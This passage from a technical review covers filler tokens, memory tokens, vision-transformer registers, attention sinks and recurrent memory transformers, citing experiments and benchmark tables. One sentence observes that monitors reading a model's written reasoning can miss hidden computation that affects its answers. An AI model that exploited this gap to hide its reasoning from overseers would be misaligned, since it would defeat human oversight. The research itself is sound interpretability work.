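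The filler positions in turn give 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions give about 20% to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay, in which the answer gets information about the question through the filler positions instead of directly. But the attention weights alone don't rule out the side effect that Shi and colleagues describe, because they don't show what information the filler positions hold.

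### Reading hidden states with the logit lens

The logit lens translates a hidden state into words or numbers before the model has finished its computation. Researchers put a hidden state from an earlier layer through the final normalization and the output matrix, as if it came from the last layer, then look at which tokens get the highest scores. This often gives sensible results because each layer adds to the existing vector, so hidden states have a similar format across layers.

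Take the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 + 6 = 80. If the model works on the sum at the filler positions, 74 and 6 should be readable there, although neither appears in the prompt. In 244 problems of this kind that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, Brauer and colleagues looked for the layer and position where each value was easiest to read:

| Value | Best position | Layer | Problems in which it was the top number |
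|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The two atomic numbers also remained readable when the model answered incorrectly, but the sum was mostly missing. That is to be expected, because the model was about to output a different number. The more informative finding is that the model had usually retrieved both facts and then added them incorrectly.

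The researchers could also recover hidden values without knowing what to look for. They subtracted the average reading over all problems, added up each token's scores across layers and positions, and had another language model interpret the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For correctly answered problems, its best two guesses contained the intermediate values 82–94% of the time, depending on the task and model. Given tokens from a different problem, it was right about 1% of the time. People who monitor models by reading their written reasoning can therefore miss computation that affects the answer, though hidden states may reveal some of it.

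### Swapping the filler between problems

A value can be readable in a hidden state without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues transplanted parts of the key-value cache between problems. Suppose one problem asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and another for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). They run both, then replace the first problem's keys and values at the filler positions with the second's, leaving everything else in the first problem unchanged. If the filler holds the retrieved fact and the model uses it, 107 should become a more likely answer.

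The other problem's answer did become more likely, but the model rarely switched to it. In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, that answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. On the systems of equations, the other problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th place in 409 pairs. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, but only 6.4% were complete swaps, so most of the changes produced some other number.

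Complete swaps may be rare because the answer position can also attend to the original question, which conflicts with the transplanted filler. The transplants therefore show that the filler contributes to the answer, but not that the model relies on it alone. They also don't measure how much of the accuracy gain comes from the content they transplant.

A more precise transplant used sums of two facts, with 53 filler positions. The researchers chose pairs of problems that differed only in the first atomic number and replaced just the 12 positions where they could read that number fairly often with the logit lens. This moved the other problem's answer up 65 places, nearly as much as the 70 places from replacing all the filler. Replacing the other 41 positions moved it up only 12 places and never swapped the answer. For the second atomic number, replacing 16 positions produced 85% of the full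 effect. This is the strongest evidence that the filler holds particular values, because if the transplant merely disturbed the model's attention, the effect wouldn't be concentrated in the positions where the right number is readable.

### One pass over more positions

The systems of equations make it possible to compare filler with written reasoning, because the intermediate values have a fixed order. In the example above, the model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens on 500 problems in each of three conditions:

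- Without filler, the values appear at the answer position, with the early steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones.
- With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the filler positions.
- With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it out.

One would expect this from the structure of a transformer. A written 79 goes back into the first layer, but a dot can't carry the 79 there, so with filler all the steps from 50 to 129 still have to fit into one pass through the layers. The comparison is visual and covers a single task, so it doesn't rule out that the model uses a somewhat different method when it has filler.

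It's still unclear why spreading the same steps over more positions helps so much. The model might keep values at separate positions so they don't interfere with each other, or compute the same value several times and combine the results. But filler is much less effective than written reasoning. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored about 51% with filler and 90.6% with 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

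## When do memory tokens serve as working memory within one input?

Some large models store retrieved facts at filler positions, and researchers add memory tokens during training to provide a dedicated place for such information. A memory token starts from the same learned vector for every input, so it can serve as working memory only if it takes in information about the current input that other positions then use. Registers in image models take in information about the input. But a learned token can also become indispensable only because it absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere, and accuracy scores can't distinguish between these two roles.

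### Memory tokens in translation

*Memory Transformer* (Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues, 2020) placed up to 20 learned tokens before the German sentence in a German-to-English translation model. The encoder has no causal mask, so the memory tokens can attend to every word and store information about the sentence in their hidden states. Every word can also attend to the memory tokens and read that information.

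Memory tokens produced small gains. In a model with six encoder layers, 10 memory tokens raised BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with reference translations, from 24.65 to 25.07, and 20 tokens raised it to 25.58. In a four-layer model, BLEU rose from 19.01 to about 19.15 with 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Each score is an average of three runs. In Transformer-XL, a language model, 20 memory tokens lowered perplexity from 24.09 to 23.95. BERT, a pretrained encoder, improved on six of nine language-understanding scores, but only when the best of five memory setups is chosen separately for each score.

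Burtsev and colleagues also tried changing how the model updates its memory:

- In one variant, separate layers update the memory tokens. BLEU fell to 24.13, below the model without memory. When all six encoder layers shared the weights of one such memory layer, it reached 25.73, the best score.
- In the bottleneck variant, words can't attend to one another, so all information between them has to pass through memory. In the four-layer model, BLEU fell to 11.20 with 10 tokens and 10.41 with 20. Since more memory didn't help, the main problem was probably that this network is harder to train.
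- In a simpler bottleneck, the encoder updates only the memory. The decoder, which writes the English text, then gets 20 memory vectors and the unprocessed word embeddings. BLEU was 16.45, so memory tokens can do much of the encoder's work when the model has no alternative.

Attention maps from the ordinary version suggest that the model uses its memory tokens as working memory. The tokens attend to words mostly in the early encoder layers and to one another in later ones, and the decoder then attends to them while it writes the translation. Removing all 20 tokens from the trained model lowered BLEU from 25.58 to 3.87, which seems to confirm that the model uses them this way.

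That test is weaker than it looks, however. Adding ten more memory tokens to the same model lowered BLEU to 7.51, although this took no storage away, while removing ten lowered it only to 14.51. The model had always had exactly 20 tokens in training, so much of the damage probably comes from the unfamiliar input. (In *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, 2022), the tokens also pass information from one segment of a long text to the next.)

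### Image patches that double as storage

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually adds a class token, whose final hidden state represents the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that several such models repurpose some of their patch tokens. In the largest version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, about 2% of patch tokens had final hidden states roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm tokens sat mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbors and contains little useful information. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training.

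To find out what the tokens contained, the researchers trained linear classifiers on one token at a time. Accuracy is in percent:

| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | 41.7 | 22.8 | |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Model of car in the image | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet category | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

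A high-norm token has lost much of the information about its own patch and gained a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to store and process global information. This is harmless in itself, but it degrades those patches for any task that needs local detail.

To fix this, they trained the model with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, and discarded them at the output. The high norms moved entirely into the registers. On the aircraft task, a classifier reached 73.3% accuracy using a high-norm patch from a model without registers and 71.1% using the register from a model with one. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation.

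Registers helped most when a method depended on clean patch features. With registers, LOST, an algorithm that finds objects in images without labels, correctly located 55.4% of objects on one test, compared with 35.3% without them. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. With registers, OpenCLIP, another image model, did slightly worse at finding objects, because the features LOST takes from it were already fairly clean.

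*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced most of this. In all four sizes of DINOv2, the version with registers scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on ImageNet. But some small models also had high-norm tokens, so size alone doesn't explain them. In PVT, a model that processes images at several resolutions, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classifying the image. Some patches in DINOv2-L received a great deal of attention without having a high norm. Adding the registers to the final classifier's usual inputs made no clear difference, presumably because the class token already contains the same information.

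Registers have since become a standard component, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes them by default. A few registers seem to be enough. One removed the visible artifacts in DINOv2, though ImageNet accuracy kept rising as more were added. *Fine-tuning Image Transformers using Learnable Memory* (2022) found little benefit beyond 10 memory tokens.

### Must a model be trained with registers?

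A model can use a register it never saw in training. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in OpenCLIP to a few neurons in the feedforward networks. These "register neurons" respond strongly at exactly the patches that become high-norm tokens. The researchers added one token to the input, initialized to zeros. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to the new token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norms moved to the added token, and the artifacts disappeared from the patches.

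Adding an untrained register to DINOv2 worked almost as well as retraining the model with registers. On the object-finding test, DINOv2 scored 32.2% without registers, 53.8% with the untrained register and 56.2% after training with registers. On image segmentation, the untrained register did as well as the trained ones.

The learned starting vector therefore matters very little here. Random or average starting values worked as well as zeros. Jiang and colleagues also merged four trained registers into one by keeping the largest value in each dimension. The merged register's effect on the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the effect of all four, where 1 would mean the same direction. This suggests that the registers mostly share one job, which may be simpler than storage.

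### Attention sinks

Language models also have tokens that attract attention out of proportion to their content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that most heads attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They argued that because softmax weights sum to 1, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Tokens that absorb this unneeded attention are called attention sinks.

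Suppose a head gives three words a score of 0 each and the sink a score of 5. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which gives 1 for each word and about 148 for the sink. The sink gets 148/151, or 98%, of the attention, and the three words share the remaining 2%. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state, which is the right result when it has nothing to contribute. Without the sink, each word would get a third of the attention, about 50 times as much as it gets with the sink.

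This is why deleting the first tokens from the KV cache can make a model's predictions much worse. When Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a long book and kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

Developers can also create a sink deliberately by putting a learned token at the start of every training text. In a model with 160 million parameters, keeping that token and the latest 1,023 tokens gave a perplexity of 18.01. An ordinary model needed several initial tokens to reach 18.05. Removing the learned token raised perplexity to 1,235. Yet that token can't have stored anything about the text, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the tokens that follow. A large loss of performance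 after tokens are removed is therefore not evidence of working memory, in this model or in the Memory Transformer.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested an even simpler sink. It trained small language models in which each head had an additional learned key with its value fixed at zero, so the key could absorb attention but pass on no information. The key received over 30% of the attention, on average, in 73% of the heads, and the first token stopped being a sink. The loss was 3.72 with this key, 3.72 with a complete learned token at the front, and 3.73 with neither, so in these models the complete token lowered the loss no more than the zero-value key did.

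Sinks also depend on how attention weights are normalized. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which weights each position independently, so the weights need not sum to 1. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Models can therefore do without sinks, but *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful to models that have them. According to the literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026), one proposal is that a sink lets a head do nothing, which limits how much information mixes between positions. The review also cites recent work arguing that sinks in models that process both images and text contain global information that affects the output.

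### How to tell a sink from a store

Since removal harms the model in either case, other tests are necessary:

| Test | If the token is only a sink | If the model uses stored content |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the token's hidden state | May still find information about the input | Finds information about the input |
| Replace its keys and values with averages over many inputs | Performance survives | Performance drops |
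| Replace its contents with those from another input | Little changes | The output shifts toward the other input |

Jiang and colleagues found that setting OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one constant key and one constant value, averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. These constants contain no information specific to the image being classified, so the model needed its high-norm tokens only as attention sinks for this task.

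Yet Baxevanakis and colleagues classified images more accurately from OpenCLIP's high-norm patches (69.5%) than from ordinary ones (59.2%). The two findings are compatible because a high-norm token, like any other, attends to the rest of the image and can pick up global information even if the model never uses it.

The evidence for storage is better in DINOv2. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained networks to reconstruct images from the model's final hidden states. Adding the four registers to the patches lowered the error in individual pixels by about 3%. When they kept an image's patches but swapped in the registers from a recolored copy, the average color of the reconstruction shifted toward that of the copy. When they used registers from a different scene, brightness changed in the expected direction in 19 of 20 cases.

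These registers contain specific information about the image, mostly about its overall appearance, and another network trained to read them can use it. The swaps don't show whether DINOv2 itself relies on this information in its later layers. Replacing its registers with constants would help answer that.

### Eight memory tokens and a Sudoku grid

Memory tokens made a much larger difference in *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026). The model has 3.2 million parameters and a single transformer layer, which it applies up to 18 times. Its input is the 81 cells of a Sudoku grid plus memory tokens, with no causal mask. The memory tokens' hidden states carry over from one step to the next, so they could hold intermediate results while the model works on the cells.

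The model also learns when to stop. After every step, it computes a halting probability for each position, and the position stops once these probabilities add up to 1. The position's output is the average of its hidden states, weighted by the same probabilities. With standard starting values, the probability is about 0.5, so positions stop after two steps. Nine of 13 training runs that started this way never solved more than 8% of puzzles. Sapunov lowered the starting probability to about 0.05, so every position uses all 18 steps at first and later learns to stop sooner.

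The puzzles are very hard, with only 17 to 24 digits given, and a solution counts only if all 81 cells are correct. The table combines two sets of experiments, the second of which penalized the model for each step it took:

| Memory tokens | Solved without penalty, three runs (%) | Solved with penalty, one run (%) | Mean steps with penalty | Positions × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3, 2.6, 2.7 | | | |
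| 4 | 55.5, 55.8, 5.4 | | | |
| 8 | 56.6, 57.7, 57.9 | 57.1 | 11.6 | 1,032 |
| 16 | 57.7, 56.5, 56.6 | 58.0 | 11.5 | 1,116 |
| 32 | 57.4, 57.4, 54.4 | 56.9 | 10.3 | 1,163 |
| 64 | 56.7, 54.9, 4.5 | 54.9 | 8.3 | 1,196 |

The model solved 2.5% of puzzles on average without memory tokens and 57.4% with 8. Varying the number from 8 to 32 made almost no difference. With 4 or 64 tokens, two runs succeeded and one failed almost completely.

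That all-or-nothing pattern looks more like a training problem than a lack of storage. If 4 tokens were too few to hold what the model needs, all three runs should have scored poorly, but two came within about two points of the best average. Training problems may also explain the failures without memory tokens, as with the 3SUM model that couldn't learn without filler.

The attention patterns are consistent with the memory tokens serving as working memory. In one head, 34% of the cells' attention goes to the memory tokens, and in two others, about 80% of the memory tokens' attention goes to the cells. But the tokens might also help by serving as attention sinks. Every cell of a Sudoku grid has to produce its own digit, whereas an image has redundant background patches that a model can use as sinks. Replacing the memory tokens' keys and values with averages over many puzzles would test this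 explanation.

Sapunov argues that memory tokens and repeated steps can substitute for each other, because the mean number of steps fell from 11.6 with 8 tokens to 8.3 with 64. Most of that drop came between 32 and 64 tokens, where accuracy also fell by two points. The 64-token run also used half the batch size of the others because of limited processor memory, so the number of tokens wasn't the only difference. Between 8 and 32 tokens, with a single run at each size, the mean fell by only 1.3 steps, which is less than the 2.5-step spread among the three 32-token runs in the experiments without a penalty.

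Even if additional tokens can replace some steps, they don't save computation. Every token is processed at every step, so going from 8 tokens to 64 raised the total number of positions processed by 16%, although the mean number of steps fell from 11.6 to 8.3. Attention computation grew faster because attention compares every position with every other. Comparisons per head rose from about 92,000 (89² × 11.6) to about 174,000 (145² × 8.3).

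Once the model had eight memory tokens, adding steps helped more than adding tokens. Sapunov took a model with 16 memory tokens, trained with the penalty and at most 18 steps, and ran it for 36 steps without further training. It solved 66% of puzzles, up from 52% at 18 steps.

Sapunov tested only this kind of puzzle and claims that memory tokens are necessary only for this very small architecture. Other looped models solve the same puzzles without such tokens. The Universal Reasoning Model reached 77.6% by adding a convolution, which mixes information between neighboring positions, to its feedforward network. The Tiny Recursive Model reached 87.4% after training on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them. At every cell, it keeps one vector for its current answer and another for its reasoning, which gives it a different form of working memory. Sapunov's model with memory tokens, when trained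 on 1,000 puzzles in the same way, memorized them but solved only 6–8% of new ones.

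## How do recurrent memory tokens carry information through long texts?

With a causal mask, a memory token can't store information about text that comes after it or provide information to text that comes before it. The Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) avoids this problem by splitting the text into segments. Memory tokens at the end of one segment collect information, and the model places their outputs at the start of the next. Nothing else passes between segments, so if the model can answer questions about an earlier segment, its memory tokens must have stored something about it. Accuracy is therefore much better evidence of storage in RMT than it is for memory tokens within a single input.

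### Reading, writing and passing on

Bulatov starts with $m$ learned memory vectors and processes the segments in order:

1. The software places one copy of the memory vectors before the segment (the read tokens) and another after it (the write tokens).
2. The transformer processes all of this in one pass. Every text token can attend to the read tokens and to earlier text in the same segment.
3. The write tokens can attend to the read tokens and the whole segment, which lets them add new information and keep or drop the old.
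4. The final hidden states of the write tokens become the memory vectors for the next segment.

If $X_s$ stands for the embeddings of segment $s$ and $M_{s-1}$ for the memory from the segment before it, the update is

$$[R_s;\,Y_s;\,M_s]=\mathrm{Transformer}\big([M_{s-1};\,X_s;\,M_{s-1}]\big)$$

The model predicts the next tokens from $Y_s$, discards the read tokens' outputs $R_s$, and passes $M_s$ to the next segment. The transformer itself doesn't change, so developers can add this kind of memory to a pretrained model.

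Transformer-XL, an earlier design, also works in segments but caches hidden states of ordinary tokens. At each layer, the current segment attends to the cached states $C$ from the layer below as well as to its own:

$$\tilde H_s^{\,l-1}=[\mathrm{SG}(C^{\,l-1});\,H_s^{\,l-1}]$$

SG ("stop gradient") means that training treats the cache as fixed, so the model never learns what would be useful to save. Each layer extends the model's reach by only about one cache length, so with 16 layers and 150 cached positions, nothing from more than about 2,400 tokens back can affect a prediction. The cache also holds one vector per position per layer, here 2,400, whereas RMT passes on only $m$ vectors and has no fixed limit on how far they can carry information.

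RMT also adds computational depth, which pause tokens don't. The last layer's memory output goes back into the first layer at each new segment, so after 16 segments in a 32-layer model, the memory has passed through 512 layers. Chain of thought creates a similar loop, but a memory vector can carry far more information than a written token.

### What segments save

In a text of 8,192 tokens, full attention covers 8,192² token pairs, or 67.1 million. Splitting the text into 16 segments of 512 tokens and adding ten read and ten write tokens to each gives 532 positions per segment, or 283,024 pairs. The total across all segments is 4.5 million pairs, about 15 times fewer. (A causal mask roughly halves both totals.) Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs with full attention but only doubles it with segments of fixed length.

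Total computation falls by much less, because the feedforward networks still process every token and the memory adds 4% more positions. In *Extending LLM Context via Associative Recurrent Memory*, Kuzmin, Rodkin and colleagues (2026) estimated the savings for Gemma-3-1B with a later version of RMT. Splitting a 32,768-token input into segments of 1,024 tokens cut computation in the full-attention layers by a factor of 32 but total computation by only a third.

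The memory savings are larger. If Llama-3.1-8B worked this way, it would store keys and values for only 532 positions at a time, which take up 70 MB instead of 1.07 GB for the whole text. It would pass on a state of ten vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 81,920 bytes, which is less than the keys and values of a single token take up.

The drawback is that segments have to run one after another. Kuzmin and colleagues' model was slower than ordinary Gemma when processing eight texts at a time, but faster with 32, which its low memory use made possible.

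### What a fixed-size state has to forget

Ten vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers hold 655,360 bits. A random token takes about 17 bits, so the vectors can't store more than about 38,600 random tokens exactly, however the model is trained. Ordinary text is more predictable, so more of it could fit, but a long enough text will always exceed the limit. The model also usually has to select what to keep before it receives a question about the text.

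The model learns what to keep in memory through backpropagation through time, in which the gradient of the loss in one segment flows back through the memory into earlier segments and adjusts what the model writes there. Bulatov sent gradients back through up to four earlier segments. This requires storing the intermediate results of all those segments, and with larger memories and more segments, training became unstable or ran out of processor memory. In a 12-layer model with 32 segments, the gradient has to pass through 384 layers.

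Training is also difficult at the start because the memory contains nothing useful yet. Reading it doesn't help the model with later segments, so the model gets little signal about what to write. Researchers therefore usually begin with one or two segments and add more as training progresses, an approach called a curriculum.

### Copying and language modeling

Bulatov first tested RMT on tasks that require information from the whole input. RMT copied sequences perfectly when 360 tokens of input and output were split into as many as nine segments, while Transformer-XL did only as well as a model without memory. With 60 memory tokens and segments of 120 tokens, accuracy began to decline once the total length exceeded 720. On quadratic equations split into six segments, RMT got 99% of the answers right and Transformer-XL 93%. RMT had no clear advantage in looking up values by key, and it did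 slightly worse with five segments.

On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a 16-layer model with segments of 50 tokens reached these perplexities:

| Model | Vectors passed to the next segment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 39.05 |
| Transformer-XL, 10 positions | 160 | 28.98 |
| Transformer-XL, 50 positions | 800 | 26.54 |
| Transformer-XL, 100 positions | 1,600 | 25.66 |
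| RMT, 1 memory token | 1 | 28.71 |
| RMT, 10 memory tokens | 10 | 26.37 |

Ten memory vectors performed slightly better than 800 cached ones, although a larger cache performed better still. A comparison using 150-token segments shows that the benefit came from passing information between segments. Ten memory tokens that carried over to the next segment lowered perplexity from 29.95 to 25.04, while ten that stayed within their segment, as in the Memory Transformer of 2020, lowered it only to 29.63.

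Adding more memory tokens soon stopped helping, with little difference between 5 and 50. Most of what helps to predict the next word is probably in the last few sentences, so training on language modeling does little to teach a model to retain information for long.

### Facts hidden in books

The BABILong benchmark does require long memory. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack*, built it from bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tasks. A program simulates people who move around and handle objects, and describes each event in a sentence such as "Mary travelled to the office." The researchers scatter these sentences through text from old books until the input has the desired length, then ask a question. QA1 asks where a person is and requires one fact. QA2 asks where an object is and requires two facts, such as who picked up the milk and where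 that person went. QA3 requires three.

They added 16 memory tokens to GPT-2, a 137-million-parameter model from 2019, and trained a separate copy for each task on 10,000 examples. During training, the texts grew from one segment of 512 tokens to 32 segments, or about 16,000 tokens. They then tested the models on inputs of up to 11 million tokens.

They also tried a variant called RMT-R, which keeps the memory states from all earlier segments. Before each new segment, the latest memory attends to all of them, with $M$ as the latest state and $P$ as the list of past states:

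$$R=\mathrm{Attention}(MW_Q,\;PW_K,\;PW_V)\,W_O$$

The results $R$ go next to the read tokens. The stored states grow slowly with the text. For 10 million tokens, they come to about 240 million numbers, or 480 MB at two bytes each, while GPT-2's keys and values would take up 369 GB.

The table shows accuracy in percent, from a later comparison that also includes Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention, and ARMT, a successor to RMT:

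| Model | QA1, 128k | QA1, 1M | QA1, 10M | QA2, 128k | QA2, 1M | QA2, 10M | QA3, 128k | QA3, 1M | QA3, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.0 | | | 8.0 | | | 4.0 | | |
| Mamba | 99.5 | | | 86.7 | | | 81.4 | | |
| RMT | 99.1 | 94.2 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 42.9 | 24.8 | 21.0 |
| RMT-R | 99.5 | 97.4 | 86.0 | 54.9 | 26.3 | 13.0 | 41.9 | 22.2 | 16.4 |
| ARMT | 99.9 | 98.5 | 89.4 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 37.0 |

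On QA1, RMT still worked at 600 times its training length. On QA2 with 10 million tokens, it scored about as well as guessing among the six possible rooms. The record for input length therefore applies only to questions that depend on a single fact.

Longer inputs in BABILong also contain no more facts than short ones. A QA1 problem has between 2 and 10, whether they are spread over 4,000 tokens or 10 million. As the text grows, the memory has to ignore more of it but doesn't have to hold more facts, so length mostly tests filtering, while the number of facts tests capacity. Kuratov and colleagues compared RMT's memory states on one example and found that they barely changed until a fact appeared.

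Keeping all past states helped on QA1 but not on QA2 or QA3. This may be because the model forms its retrieval query from memory written before it reaches the question, so it can't search for the facts needed for the answer.

### A lookup table in every layer

ARMT, the Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer, is the work of Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer*. It gives each layer a matrix $A$ that works like a lookup table. After every segment, the layer turns each of its memory tokens into a key $k$ and a value $v$ and stores the pair in the matrix. In the next segment, every token forms a query $q$ and reads

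$$y=\frac{A\,\phi(q)}{z^\top\phi(q)}$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function that helps keep different keys apart, and $z$ keeps track of the stored keys. Before storing a new pair, the layer looks up the value $\bar v$ that it already has for that key, then replaces it:

$$A\leftarrow A+\beta\,(v-\bar v)\,\phi(k)^\top,\qquad z\leftarrow z+\gamma\,\phi(k),\qquad \gamma=1-\frac{z^\top\phi(k)}{\lVert\phi(k)\rVert^2}$$

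The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the new value replaces the old.

If the matrix holds "kitchen" under a key for Mary and a later segment moves her to the hallway, an update with $\beta=1$ subtracts "kitchen" and adds "hallway". The key is already in $z$, so $\gamma$ is 0 and $z$ stays the same. Without this correction, $z$ would count the key twice, and a lookup would return "hallway" at half strength. When Rodkin and colleagues left the correction out, they found that such errors ruined the memory after hundreds of updates.

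The matrices still have a fixed size, but they hold more than RMT's memory does. In tests with lists of keys and values, ARMT stored the most pairs, followed by Mamba and then RMT. Passing RMT's memory tokens on separately at every layer, without matrices, didn't help, so the improvement seems to come from the lookup mechanism. ARMT was trained with 50 updates but still recalled the latest values correctly after 500.

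ARMT adds less depth than RMT because each layer's memory goes to the same layer in the next segment instead of back to the first layer. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) estimates that ARMT's depth grows in proportion to the number of layers plus the number of segments. For 32 layers and 16 segments, that is about 48 steps, compared with 512 for RMT.

The best-known ARMT result is 79.9% on QA1 with 50 million tokens, but this comes from the best of three trained models. The three averaged 49.6%, with a standard deviation of 40 points, so at least one must have failed almost completely. ARMT's extra capacity also helped only when the training task required it. ARMT predicted Wikipedia text no better than RMT, and Rodkin and colleagues observed that it tended to keep only the last segment in memory.

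### How much comes from training on the tasks?

The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because GPT-4 saw a few examples in its prompt, while each small model had trained on 10,000 problems of the same type. In *BABILong*, a longer paper from later that year, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the facts use few names and objects, so a fine-tuned model can quickly learn which words distinguish them from the books.

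Other models also improved greatly with training. After fine-tuning on 1,000 QA1 problems, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B each did about equally well at every length they could accept (up to 16,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 32,000 for Mistral-7B), though not as well as RMT. Mamba has no memory tokens, yet at 128,000 tokens it matched RMT on QA1 and did far better on QA2 and QA3.

Kuzmin and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Gemma-3-1B on all five of the first BABILong tasks together, using inputs of up to 5,120 tokens, once with its ordinary attention and once with ARMT and segments of 1,024 tokens. The table shows average accuracy over the tasks, in percent:

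| Model | No book text | 4k tokens | 32k tokens | All lengths up to 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma without training on the tasks | 54 | 23 | 2 | 22 |
| Gemma trained on the tasks | 95 | 97 | 80 | 83 |
| Gemma with ARMT, trained on the tasks | 100 | 95 | 88 | 94 |

Training on the tasks raised the overall average by 61 points, and ARMT added another 11. Ordinary attention did slightly better than ARMT at 4,000 tokens, and most of ARMT's advantage came at 64,000 tokens, twice the longest input Gemma accepts. On QA5, for example, ordinary Gemma scored 25% at that length and ARMT scored 97%. Training therefore accounts for nearly all of the advantage at lengths similar to the training examples, and recurrent memory lets a model stay accurate on much longer inputs.

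### Memory tokens on code and government reports

Kuzmin and colleagues also tested ARMT on more realistic texts. One task was to name the type of a variable in a long stretch of Python code, and the other was to answer questions about government reports. Training used inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. Code scores are accuracy in percent, and report scores are ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B | Code, up to 8k | Code, 32k–65k | Reports, up to 8k | Reports, 32k–65k |
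|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 79.7 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 |
| RMT | | | 22.4 | 10.8 |
| ARMT | 74.9 | 74.1 | 29.9 | 21.5 |
| ARMT with further pretraining | 76.7 | 77.7 | 30.8 | 22.8 |

Ordinary attention did better on short inputs, especially on the reports. The drop from 35.1 to 29.9 is about 15%, though Kuzmin and colleagues call this a minor trade-off. Beyond 32,000 tokens, the software had to cut off part of ordinary Gemma's input, so the right answer was often missing. A model with a longer context window wouldn't have this problem. RMT was worse than ARMT at every length.

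The set-up also makes the task easier for a recurrent memory, because the researchers put the question before the text. The model can use the question to pick out relevant information as it processes each segment. If the question came at the end, the model would have to store anything that might be relevant, and its scores would probably be lower.

Training on more segments raised scores on code beyond 32,000 tokens from 11.6% with two segments to 60.7% with up to four and 74.1% with eight. Training on only two segments apparently doesn't teach a model to keep information through many updates. Further pretraining on 19 billion tokens of ordinary text, in sequences of eight segments, made the curriculum unnecessary, but it took about 100 hours on eight H100 processors.

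Most layers didn't need a memory. Gemma's accuracy on code over all lengths was 77.6% with memory matrices in only 5 of its 26 layers, and 74.4% with matrices in every layer. Mamba, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored higher at 81.0%, but its accuracy fell to 66.2% beyond 32,000 tokens.

### How much can a memory vector hold?

Doubling the number of memory tokens from 16 to 32 didn't help ARMT on either task. This could mean that 16 vectors have enough room, or that the model can't learn to use more. An experiment on storage capacity suggests that the vectors have a great deal of unused room.

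Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tuned a one-vector soft prompt for each text until a frozen model could predict the text from it. With one vector of 4,096 numbers, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens, meaning that it predicted over 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct tokens before each one. If every bit of the vector were usable, it could in theory hold at most about 3,860 random tokens. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B stored 7,168 tokens in 16 of them.

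The limit depended on how predictable the text was. The 8-billion-parameter model reached only 792 tokens on random words, but the vector reduced the total cross-entropy by about as much as it did for book passages. The vector apparently supplies only the information that the model couldn't have predicted.

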